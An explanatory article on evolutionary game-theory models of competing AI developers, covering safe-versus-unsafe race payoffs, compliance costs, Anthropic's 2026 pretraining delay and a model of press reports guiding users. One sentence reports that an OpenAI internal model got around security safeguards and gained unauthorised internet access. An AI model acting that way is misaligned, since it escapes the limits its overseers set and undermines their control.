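# Can Reputation, Pledges and Regulation Make Safe AI Development Stable? Evolutionary Models of Competing Developers

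## How evolutionary models represent the choice between safe and unsafe development

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviour spreads through a population when more successful individuals leave more offspring or attract more imitators. John Maynard Smith and George R. Price founded it in 1973 with an analysis of contests between animals. Economists, physicists and computer scientists have since adopted it (Han, 2023, *Evolutionary game theory*). Since about 2019, The Anh Han of Teesside University and a few co-authors have applied it to companies and countries competing to develop artificial intelligence (AI).

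Safety precautions, such as testing a system before release, require money and time. In evolutionary models of AI development, a safe developer takes these precautions and an unsafe one skips them, so the safe developer may fall behind. Researchers use the models to study whether safe development survives when developers copy whichever strategy earns the most. If it does not survive unaided, they examine whether bad press, lost customers, public pledges or a regulator would change the result. These models share a few tools, and many use the same hypothetical race.

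### Payoffs, copying and stability

Every such model begins with a table of payoffs, which lists what each strategy earns against each other strategy. Suppose that developers meet in pairs and earn these invented amounts:

| | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| A safe developer earns | 5 | 1 |
| An unsafe developer earns | 4 | 3 |

A strategy's average payoff depends on the mix of safe and unsafe developers in the population. If 80% of developers are safe, a safe developer earns an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 and an unsafe one earns 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8. If only half are safe, a safe developer earns 3 and an unsafe one earns 3.5, so unsafe development pays more.

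Classical game theory is used to work out what a fully rational developer should do, given that its rivals are rational too. Evolutionary models don't assume full rationality. Developers in these models see how their rivals are doing and tend to copy those that do better, which takes very little thought. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in their review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, call this cultural evolution to distinguish it from genetic evolution.

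For a very large population the usual description is the replicator equation. A strategy's share x of the population changes at the rate

x × (what the strategy earns − what the population earns on average).

When 80% of developers are safe, safe developers earn 4.2 and the population average is 4.12, so the safe share grows at a rate of 0.8 × (4.2 − 4.12) = 0.064. When half are safe, the average is 3.25 and the safe share shrinks at a rate of 0.125. The two strategies earn the same when two-thirds of developers are safe. The population moves towards universal safety above this tipping point and towards no safe developers below it.

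A strategy that has died out can never return under this equation, because nobody is left to copy. Modellers therefore add mutation, which means that a developer occasionally tries a strategy at random instead of copying. The mutation rate is the share of decisions made this way, such as one in a thousand.

The world has few AI developers, and in a small population luck matters. The race models, which typically have 100 developers, handle this with a rule that Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took from statistical physics. Pick one developer, A, at random and let it compare its payoff f_A with the payoff f_B of another. A copies B with probability

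1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

This is the Fermi rule. The number β, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly payoffs guide the choice. At β = 0 the developer tosses a coin. Take the half-safe market again, where a safe developer that earns 3 looks at an unsafe one that earns 3.5. It switches with probability 0.62 if β = 1 and 0.99 if β = 10. Mistakes in the other direction also happen, with probability 0.38 and less than 0.01. (In an infinite population the Fermi rule does not turn into exactly the replicator equation, a point that *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) makes. With two strategies the direction of change is the same and only the speed differs.)

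Because developers sometimes copy a less successful rival, a single newcomer's strategy can spread to the whole population by chance. The probability that this happens is called the fixation probability. In a population of 100, it is 1 in 100 for a newcomer that earns exactly what everyone else earns. With β = 1, it rises to 9.5% if the newcomer always earns 0.1 more than the others, and drops to about 1 in 210,000 if it always earns 0.1 less.

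A state of the population is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers with another strategy earn less than the residents and so fail to spread. In the invented market, the all-safe and all-unsafe states are both stable. A lone unsafe developer among safe ones earns 4 while they earn 5, and a lone safe developer among unsafe ones earns 1 while they earn 3. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* gives cases in which selection works against the first few newcomers but still favours their eventual takeover, so a stable state in a finite population must resist takeover as well as invasion.

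When two states are both stable, modellers use risk dominance to judge which to expect. The risk-dominant strategy is the one that earns more when half the population uses each. In the invented market that is the unsafe strategy, which earns 3.5 against 3 for the safe one, although developers earn 5 each if all are safe and only 3 if all are unsafe. Adding up each strategy's row in the payoff table gives the same ranking, with 5 + 1 = 6 for safe and 4 + 3 = 7 for unsafe. Traulsen and Hauert show that, under the Fermi rule in a large population, the risk-dominant strategy has the higher fixation probability at every intensity of selection. If mutations are rare, the population switches between the two uniform states and spends more of its time in the risk-dominant one. Copying would therefore leave the invented developers unsafe most of the time, even though they would be better off if all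 were safe and universal safety would resist invasion.

### The baseline race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) introduced the race that later models of competing developers build on. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams already skimped on precautions to finish first, but they did not adapt to one another over time. The evolutionary version added this adaptation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study in which language models play the race, still uses a safe speed of 1 and an unsafe speed of 1.5.

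Two developers compete to be first to dominate some field through AI, which takes W rounds of work at normal speed. A safe developer pays a cost c in every round and advances at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances at speed s, which is greater than 1, so it needs only W/s rounds, or about 67 when W = 100 and s = 1.5. Each round yields a market benefit b, which the two share in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first takes a prize B, and developers that tie split it. With probability p_r, a disaster wipes out everything an unsafe developer has gained. This risk is proportional to how often a developer acts unsafely, so one that does so half the time runs half the risk.

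Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, write the payoffs in their simplest form, as averages per round:

| | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Unsafe | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + b/2) |

Two safe developers tie, so each gets half the prize B spread over W rounds, plus half the market, minus the safety cost. A safe developer that meets an unsafe one wins no prize and keeps only the smaller share of the market. The unsafe developer wins the whole prize in W/s rounds, or sB/W per round, if no disaster happens. Two unsafe developers also tie, but they finish sooner.

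The standard parameter values are c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. With these values, two safe developers earn 51 each, and a safe developer against an unsafe one earns 0.6. An unsafe developer earns 152.4 × (1 − p_r) against a safe rival and 77 × (1 − p_r) against an unsafe one. The prize supplies 50 of the 51 that each safe developer earns against another. The thresholds are simple because, with a prize this large, every term without B can be dropped.

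When is safety jointly better? A population of safe developers must earn more than a population of unsafe ones:

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W), which means p_r > 1 − 1/s.

When does copying select safety? The safe row of the table must add up to more than the unsafe row. The safe developer gets B/(2W) from one pairing and practically nothing from the other, so the condition is

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sB/(2W)) = (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W), which means p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

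For s = 1.5 the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. They cut the range of risk into three zones. Below 0.33, in what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, unsafe development pays the developers more as a group and copying leads them to it. Above 0.78, in the compliance zone, both considerations point to safety. Between the two lies the dilemma zone, where developers would jointly gain from safety and copying takes them to unsafe development. It covers nearly half of all possible risks. With the standard numbers, the payoffs run as follows:

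| p_r | Each earns if all are safe | Each earns if all are unsafe | A lone unsafe developer among safe ones earns | Copying favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | unsafe |
| 0.6 | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | unsafe |
| 0.7 | 51 | 23.1 | 45.7 | unsafe |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | safe |

The rows for 0.6 and 0.7 both fall in the dilemma zone, but universal safety is stable only at 0.7. At a risk of 0.6, a lone unsafe developer earns 61 while its rivals earn 51, so safety cannot hold even if everyone starts out safe. At 0.7, the same developer earns less than its rivals. Universal safety becomes stable when B/(2W) exceeds (1 − p_r) × sB/W, which happens when p_r is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. Even then, safety spreads only if enough developers are already safe. At a risk of 0.7, about 81% must be safe before the rest copy them. A temporary push could in principle be enough to reach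 that share. Below 0.67, any remedy has to stay in force, because the incentive to defect returns when it lapses.

Neither threshold formula contains c or b. If the safety cost doubles from 1 to 2, the exact lower threshold for the standard numbers rises from 0.34 to 0.35, and the upper one hardly moves. The monetary cost of safety therefore has almost no effect in a short race for a huge prize, where the outcome depends on how much safety slows a developer down.

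The innovation zone depends on measuring payoffs as averages per round, so a prize that arrives 1.5 times as fast counts for 1.5 times as much, even when both developers speed up and neither gains on the other. This suits firms that go from one product race to the next better than it suits a single race with one decisive prize. If the table listed the total prize instead, two safe developers would share B in full, while two unsafe developers would share B discounted by the risk of disaster. Safety would then give the higher joint payoff at any risk above zero, and the innovation zone would vanish. The charge of over-regulation therefore depends on how the model values speed, because over-regulation in these models means suppressing fast development where it would have given the developers the higher joint payoff.

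Han and colleagues add a third strategy, conditional safety, which starts safe and then repeats whatever the rival did in the previous round. With a large prize, it beats unsafe development under the same condition as unconditional safety does, since one lost round is enough to lose the race, so the zones stay the same. Adding competitors raises the upper threshold, because it becomes more likely that at least one team cuts corners and takes the prize. With N teams the upper threshold is 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five teams and s = 1.5 this is 0.94, while the lower threshold stays at 0.33.

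In long races, where W is so large that the prize is negligible per round, the outcome depends instead mainly on the market benefit and the safety cost. With c = 1, b = 4 and no detection of unsafe conduct, developers jointly earn more from safety when the risk exceeds 0.5, but copying already favours conditional safety over unsafe development when the risk exceeds 0.25. Between those values, developers end up more careful than is good for their joint earnings, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking there. The advice can therefore reverse depending on how far away the prize is, or if the risk or the speed advantage is estimated wrongly. Han concedes that data on both are usually missing in the early years of a technology.

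### What the race leaves out

The race model leaves out customers and the press, so nobody can switch to a rival, wait for a safer product or report on which developers are safe. The market benefit b arrives every round and goes mostly to the faster developer, however carelessly it works. This was a choice about where to begin, since Han, Pereira and Lenaerts had already named public opinion and consumer practice as possible incentives in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, the 2019 research agenda that preceded the model.

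The original race represents exposure crudely. In each round, an unsafe developer has some probability of being found out, in which case it earns nothing from that round's market. In a short race, this changes neither threshold, even if the developer keeps losing market income for many rounds after discovery, because it still collects the prize, which is much larger than the lost income. Customers and journalists can therefore alter the outcome of a short race only if their disapproval affects the prize itself or slows the unsafe developer down. In a long race, exposure matters much more because market income makes up most of the winnings.

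Joint payoff here also counts only what the developers earn. Han and colleagues test a version in which the safe rival also loses part of its payoff in a disaster, but the thresholds for large prizes do not change, because a safe developer that has lost the race has little payoff left. Neither version includes harm to people outside the race, and including it would lower the risk at which safety becomes the better outcome.

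All developers in the model are also equally able, and each follows one fixed strategy throughout a race. Experiments with human players suggest that fixing the strategy matters, because people respond to their position in the race, as the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) indicates.

### Three meanings of survival

Saying that safety survives can mean that a safe population resists invaders, that safety returns after each collapse, or that the population is safe for a large share of a very long period. Papers that model developers, users and regulators differ in which of these they report, and the answer for the same game can depend on which one is used.

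An example in Traulsen and Hauert shows how much they can differ. Members of a group can pay into a common pot, which is multiplied by some factor and shared equally among everyone in the group, including those who paid nothing. They can also stay out and live on a small fixed income. When most people pay, free-riding earns the most. When most people free-ride, staying out is better. When most stay out, the few groups that still form are so small that paying in is worthwhile again, and the cycle restarts. No state in this game is stable. In the replicator equation, if the multiplication factor is above 2, the shares of the three strategies cycle forever.

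In the same game, a finite population with rare mutations and strong selection spends on average 25% of the time with everyone cooperating, 25% with everyone free-riding and 50% with everyone staying out. Without the option to stay out, the population would free-ride almost all the time. The option therefore increases cooperation, but a test for stability would not show this.

Cooperation can also be common on average without being stable. When some players both contribute and punish free-riders, a population of 100 spends 94% of its time in the state where everyone does both. But players who contribute without punishing earn just as much in that state, so they can replace the punishers by chance. Free-riders then spread because nobody punishes them.

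This gap also appears in the AI race, even in the compliance zone. At a risk of 0.9, copying favours safety, and a population of 100 developers is safe almost all of the time in the long run. But a population of only unsafe developers is also stable. A lone safe developer earns 0.6 against the others' 7.7, and safe developers do better only once they make up more than about 17% of the population. Under the Fermi rule with β = 0.1, a value that Han and colleagues use, the lone safe developer has about a 1 in 6,600 chance of converting everyone else. If one comparison in 10,000 led some developer to try safety, the population would need about 66 million comparisons to become safe, or 660,000 per developer, and each comparison uses the result of a whole race. With β = 0.01, the chance rises to about 1 in 63 and the wait is a hundred times shorter, but that is still 6,300 comparisons per developer.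 A population that starts out unsafe could therefore stay unsafe for longer than any industry has existed, even though its long-run average is close to 100% safe.

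## How safety requirements and oversight change the cost of developing safely

The race model represents the whole monetary cost of safety as one number, c, which only safe developers pay. A real developer may have to pay for tests, compliance with a voluntary standard, reports and audits, and some of these costs fall on its unsafe rivals too. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, model a market in which users can consult the press before adopting a product. Their cost of safety includes both extra development work and the effort of meeting regulatory or voluntary requirements. They set the unsafe developer's cost to zero, so the safe developer's cost measures how much more it pays than an unsafe one.

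### The cost gap

The cost gap is this difference after subtracting the penalties that an unsafe developer can expect:

cost gap = direct safety work + voluntary requirements + oversight costs that only safe developers pay − expected penalties on unsafe developers.

An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of paying it. A fine of 0.8 with a 10% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 0.08.

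The formula omits costs that every developer pays because, under both the Fermi rule and the replicator equation, copying depends only on differences in earnings. A requirement that costs every developer the same amount doesn't change those differences.

In the example below, a developer earns 0.40 when a user adopts its product, and direct safety work costs 0.10. Both are standard values from Correia da Fonseca and colleagues. The other amounts are invented for illustration, and the example assumes that every user adopts every product. Each row adds one item to the row above.

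| | A safe developer earns | An unsafe developer earns | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct safety work costs 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A voluntary standard costs its adopters 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| A reporting duty costs every developer 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Unsafe developers expect a penalty of 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The standard and the reporting duty each cost a safe developer 0.05, but only the standard widens the payoff gap between unsafe and safe development. Even with the penalty, unsafe development earns 0.07 more. To close that gap, a safe developer would have to earn at least 0.07 extra from customers who avoid unsafe products.

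A small added cost can matter when safe development already costs much more than unsafe development. In simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, cooperation between developers and users breaks down when safety costs more than about 0.25, with the other parameters at their standard values. If direct safety work cost 0.22, a voluntary standard costing 0.05 would raise the total to 0.27, above that threshold. A reporting duty on all developers would not have this effect, because safe and unsafe developers would both pay for it.

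This holds only if unsafe developers file the reports. If poor enforcement lets them skip the reports too, they save another 0.05, the gap before penalties grows from 0.15 to 0.20, and the duty works like a voluntary standard.

A cost that every developer pays can also drive developers out of a market. The models can't show this because they keep the number of developers fixed. Meta declined to release an advanced model in the European Union (EU), citing regulatory uncertainty, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026).

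In Han and colleagues' model of voluntary commitments, every developer that pledges bears a cost each round, even if it then cheats. This cost puts an honest pledger at a disadvantage against a rival that openly refuses to pledge, but not against one that pledges and then cheats.

A voluntary standard may also offset part of its cost by attracting recruits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues this in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in that practice after a few candidates told them so. If rivals then adopt the practice, they bear its cost too, and the cost gap between developers closes again. This is one executive's account of his own company's recruiting, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect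 is.

### Money against delay

In the short race of Han and colleagues, the prize is worth 100 a round and safety costs only 1, so the delay from developing safely matters far more than the direct cost.

If safety costs money but no time, the developers always tie. A safe developer earns 51 a round and an unsafe one earns 52 × (1 − p_r), where p_r is the risk of disaster, so safety pays better once p_r exceeds about 2%. If safety also slows a developer down by 1%, a safe developer loses every race against an unsafe rival, and copying favours safety only if p_r exceeds 67%. For money alone to raise the threshold to 67%, safety would have to cost about 35 a round instead of 1.

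The jump is this abrupt because the developer that finishes first takes the whole prize, however narrow its lead. If luck also affected who finished first, a 1% slowdown would reduce the chance of winning only somewhat. Even then, each percentage point of that chance would be worth 1 per round, as much as the entire safety cost.

Subsidies and small fines therefore achieve little in a short race. With the standard speed advantage of 1.5 and a risk of 0.6, which puts the race in the dilemma zone, copying would still favour unsafe development even if a government paid the whole cost of safety. An expected penalty of about 10 a round, or 10 times the cost of safety, would make universal safety stable, but copying would favour safety only if the penalty were about 20.

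A simulation by Han and colleagues gives a similar result. Unsafe developers have a 50% chance of being found out each round, which amounts to an expected penalty of 1.2 against a safe rival. This exceeds the safety cost of 1, so the cost gap is negative, but unsafe developers still dominate at a risk of 0.6.

The cost gap is a better guide in long races and where no such prize exists, as in the media model.

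### Estimates of compliance costs

The most widely cited estimates concern the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives estimates of up to €400,000 to bring a system into compliance and up to 17% on top of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues and the €400,000 to a 2024 publication by Koh and colleagues. Both sources predate February 2025, when the first provisions of the Act began to apply.

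The 17% can be roughly compared with the example above. If a product's revenue at least covers its development cost, 17% of that cost is at most 17% of revenue, or about 0.07 when revenue is 0.40. This is less than the 0.10 that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues assume for safety. The two costs also overlap, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems require work, such as risk management and cybersecurity, that a careful developer might do anyway.

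How much the 17% adds to the cost gap between developers depends on which of them avoid it. If every developer complied, the extra cost would lower profits but leave the gap unchanged. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high costs tempt firms to escape as many of the requirements as possible, while the Act's heavy fines push them to stay within the letter of the law. A firm that avoids the requirements without breaking the letter of the law saves the money and can expect no penalty, so the fines do not narrow the gap between it and a developer that does the work.

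*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 practitioners, and seven (47%) reported spending less than ten hours a month on compliance with rules such as the AI Act and the EU's data protection law. Ten hours is about 6% of a full-time month. The sample is tiny, and the hours may well rise because most of the organisations were still at an early stage of preparation. Some participants also expected project delays, or substantial rework if problems came to light late. In a race, those delays could set a developer back more than the hours spent on compliance.

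Estimates for the United States are even less certain. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, an analysis also published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, calls compliance-cost estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play compliance officers at companies subject to new California privacy provisions and a federal rule. The language models predicted costs much higher than the official estimates.

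AEI (2025) used four language models in the same way to estimate the cost of complying with AB 1018, a proposed California law on automated systems that make consequential decisions. The estimates ranged from $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade, or $200,000 to $600,000 a year. AEI criticised the bill for covering almost any computation in a business, and a broad reading of a bill produces a high estimate. No firm had yet had to comply with the bill, so the estimates could not be compared with actual spending.

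These US figures don't cover California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, the state laws aimed at developers of the most advanced models. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it close to California's. This should spare developers some duplicate work. Both laws apply to all developers above a certain size. To the extent that these developers comply, the costs lower their profits without making safe development less attractive than unsafe development.

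For the largest developers, such amounts are small compared with the cost of building a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. €400,000 is less than 1% of that. The comparison is rough, because the €400,000 is an estimate for certain types of AI system and developers of the largest models have further duties.

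Direct spending on safety is probably the larger cost, but it is harder to estimate. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. That could mean 10% or 40%, and it includes work that a developer could cut without making its products less safe.

### Anthropic's training delay

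Bengio and colleagues warn that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. In autumn 2026, two leading developers delayed training, an earlier stage than release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

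Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and says no security incident prompted it.

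ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress by January is not good enough. It also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks of lost progress would equal about twelve weeks of progress a year earlier.

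But a six-week delay in pretraining need not set progress back six weeks, because research continues in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have used the time and computing power for later training stages anyway. If so, the delay had even less effect.

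Amodei compares the delay with the gap between competitors, while Lifland estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive. A company could lose ground to a rival without much change in that date. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors were not alarmed, though a single day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

In the same essay, Amodei also announced a waiting period, which may cause a longer delay. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that, if the company kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much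 Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models are to come, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

These delays are much shorter than those in the standard race. With a speed advantage of 1.5, a safe developer takes twelve months to do what an unsafe one does in eight. The next table applies the same formulas to shorter delays, assuming that a safe developer loses the stated time once a year and its rival loses none.

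| Time lost each year | Speed advantage | Developers jointly gain from safety above a risk of | Copying favours safety above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Six weeks | 1.13 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Two and a half days | 1.007 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

Shorter delays make safety worthwhile for developers as a group at much lower risks, but they do little to make individual developers choose it. The dilemma zone therefore widens, while the innovation zone, where the objection of over-regulation applies, almost disappears.

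The table is based on the model's assumption that competitors start level, so even a delay of two and a half days decides who finishes first. A developer that starts ahead loses its place only if the delay is longer than its lead. A six-week delay would put a company with a one-month lead behind, but not one with a three-month lead.

A delay that all competitors share, by contrast, leaves the speed advantage unchanged because it slows everyone down, like the reporting duty in the first example. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) similarly argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei added that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. The delay also has to bind everyone, because in the model a rival that ignores it gains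 the speed advantage that the others have given up.

### Small developers

Compliance costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's size. A €400,000 bill is 20% of a €2 million budget but 0.2% of a €200 million one. In their paper on voluntary commitments, Han and colleagues repeat the warning that heavy regulation burdens start-ups and can leave a few large companies dominating a market. A fixed cost also gives a small firm more reason to cut corners, because doing so saves a larger share of its revenue.

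The usual reply is that laws can exempt small developers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that thresholds based on development cost or computing power let regulators focus on the most advanced models and spare smaller developers. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and places additional obligations on its developer, if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic). US bills often set thresholds based on computing power, its cost or the developer's revenue, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

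This answers the objection for laws about the most advanced models, but not for rules that depend on what a product does. The EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets access to education, also apply to small companies, and the €400,000 estimate matters most to them.

Exemptions also let a developer just below the threshold avoid a cost that a rival just above it has to pay. This matters little for the most advanced models as long as building one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, because a small firm can't compete for the prize anyway. It would matter more if developers could stay under the threshold by counting their costs or computing power differently. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* therefore calls for clear accounting standards.

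## The view that media and customers are enough

A safe developer can make up for its higher costs if enough customers avoid its unsafe rivals. Customers have to know which products are safe, and the press is one place where they could find out. In the media model of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, which has no regulator, reports alone can keep many developers acting safely if the reports are accurate enough and neither they nor safety costs too much. The researchers still think that ensuring safety in all circumstances also takes enforcement, mainly by governments.

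Companies react to bad press. In May 2024, a Google search feature that used AI to write short answers recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. The answer went viral on social media, news outlets picked it up, and Google adjusted the feature. After an investigation by the news site Vox, OpenAI removed contract clauses that stopped departing employees from disparaging it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite both cases, but neither shows customers leaving, which the model depends on.

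In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei makes the related argument that the way Anthropic competes in the market can spark a "race to the top" on safety. That would require rivals to copy a careful company because it does well, whereas developers in the model become careful because carelessness loses them sales.

### Two kinds of developer and four kinds of user

The model does not include a race, so building safely costs developers money but does not slow them down. In each round, one user meets one developer, which has built either a safe product or an unsafe one. If the user adopts the product, the developer earns b_c, and the user gains b_u if the product is safe or loses c_u if it is unsafe. Building safely costs the developer c_c whether or not the user adopts the product.

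Users choose among four strategies:

- A blind adopter adopts every product.
- A refuser adopts nothing.
- A checking user pays c_i for a report from an outlet that investigates, and adopts the product only if the report is good. The report is correct with probability q, the media accuracy.
- A casual reader follows a free outlet that does not investigate and is right half the time.

The price c_i stands for the cost of the investigation, which the outlet passes on to its readers in one way or another. Users copy only other users, and developers only other developers. The standard values are b_c = b_u = 0.4, c_u = 0.8, c_c = c_i = 0.1 and q = 0.9, which give these payoffs in the table by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues:

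| User | User earns if the product is safe | User earns if it is unsafe | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | 0 | 0 | −c_c = −0.10 | 0 |
| Blind adopter | b_u = 0.40 | −c_u = −0.80 | b_c − c_c = 0.30 | b_c = 0.40 |
| Casual reader | 0.5b_u = 0.20 | −0.5c_u = −0.40 | 0.5b_c − c_c = 0.10 | 0.5b_c = 0.20 |
| Checking user | qb_u − c_i = 0.26 | −(1 − q)c_u − c_i = −0.18 | qb_c − c_c = 0.26 | (1 − q)b_c = 0.04 |

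A casual reader always earns half of what a blind adopter earns. When adopting is beneficial on average, blind adopters do better than casual readers, and when it isn't, refusers do. Casual readers therefore disappear quickly in the simulations.

### How many users have to check

Refusers, blind adopters and casual readers treat safe and unsafe developers alike, so a safe developer that meets any of them ends up 0.10 behind an unsafe one. Only checking users make a difference. They adopt a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q, so each of them is worth (2q − 1)b_c more to a safe developer than to an unsafe one. Safety pays if

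share of checking users > cost gap / ((2q − 1)b_c).

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues do not print this formula, but it follows directly from their payoffs. At the standard values the denominator is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The cost gaps from the earlier example then require these shares:

| Situation | Cost gap | Share of users who must check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct safety work only | 0.10 | 31% |
| With a voluntary standard | 0.15 | 47% |
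| With the standard and an expected penalty of 0.08 | 0.07 | 22% |

The voluntary standard thus raises the required share by half. If the gap exceeds 0.32, safety doesn't pay even when every user checks.

Cooperation in the simulations already breaks down at a safety cost of about 0.25. At that cost, unsafe developers have the advantage until 78% of users check, and the simulations start with only 25% doing so. By the time enough users check, there may be too few safe developers left to make checking worthwhile.

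Accuracy matters as much as price. With a gap of 0.10 and outlets that are right 70% of the time, safety pays only if at least 63% of users check. If outlets are right less than 62.5% of the time, safety cannot pay however many users check. All users in the model buy the same amount. If some bought more, the threshold would apply to the share of sales rather than the share of customers.

### The cycle

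Whether users check depends on how many developers are safe. The payoff table gives these average earnings:

| Safe developers | Refuser earns | Checking user earns | Blind adopter earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | −0.05 | −0.44 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Checking is the best choice when between 41% and 82% of developers are safe. Below 41%, so few products are worth having that it is cheaper to refuse them all. Above 82%, checking costs more than it saves. These numbers produce a cycle:

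1. With a middling share of safe developers, checking users earn the most and other users copy them.
2. Once more than 31% of users check, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones and spread.
3. Once more than 82% of developers are safe, blind adopters earn more than checking users, because they save the price of the report and never turn down a safe product over a false alarm. Checking declines.
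4. Once fewer than 31% of users check, unsafe developers earn more and spread at the expense of the blind adopters.
5. Once fewer than 82% of developers are safe, checking pays again.

The root problem is free-riding among users. Checking users give up some of their payoff to keep developers honest, and blind adopters benefit without checking. In a fully safe market, a blind adopter's payoff is 0.40 and a checking user's is 0.26.

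For the same reason, a state where every developer builds safely and every user adopts would be stable only if building safely were cheaper than building unsafely (a negative c_c), as Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find. If every user adopts blindly, a lone unsafe developer saves the safety cost and loses no sales.

The cycle turns around a point at which 31% of users check and 82% of developers are safe. Under the standard replicator equation, these are also the averages over a full cycle. The second number follows from the users' payoffs alone:

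average share of safe developers = (qc_u − c_i) / (qc_u + (1 − q)b_u).

While the cycle lasts, the average share of safe developers depends on neither the safety cost nor a penalty on developers. If a fine cuts the cost gap from 0.10 to 0.05, the average share of users who check falls from 31% to 16%, and the share of safe developers stays at 82%. Users respond to the fine by checking less, which cancels its effect. A penalty raises average safety only if it closes the gap completely, which ends the cycle. Lowering the price of reports from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the average share of safe developers to 88%.

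### Collapse and recovery

The market can get stuck with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to adopt, instead of reaching the cycle. A developer that switches to safety then pays 0.10 and sells nothing. A user who starts checking pays for reports that are almost all negative, and sometimes adopts an unsafe product because a report was wrong. Nobody gains by changing strategy alone, so this state is stable for any realistic values of the parameters.

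Small differences at the start can decide a market's outcome. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran one case with a safety cost of 0.20 and a checking price of 0.05, so that 63% of users had to check. The four kinds of user began with equal shares. The market settled into the cycle when half of the developers were safe at the start, but collapsed when only 45% were.

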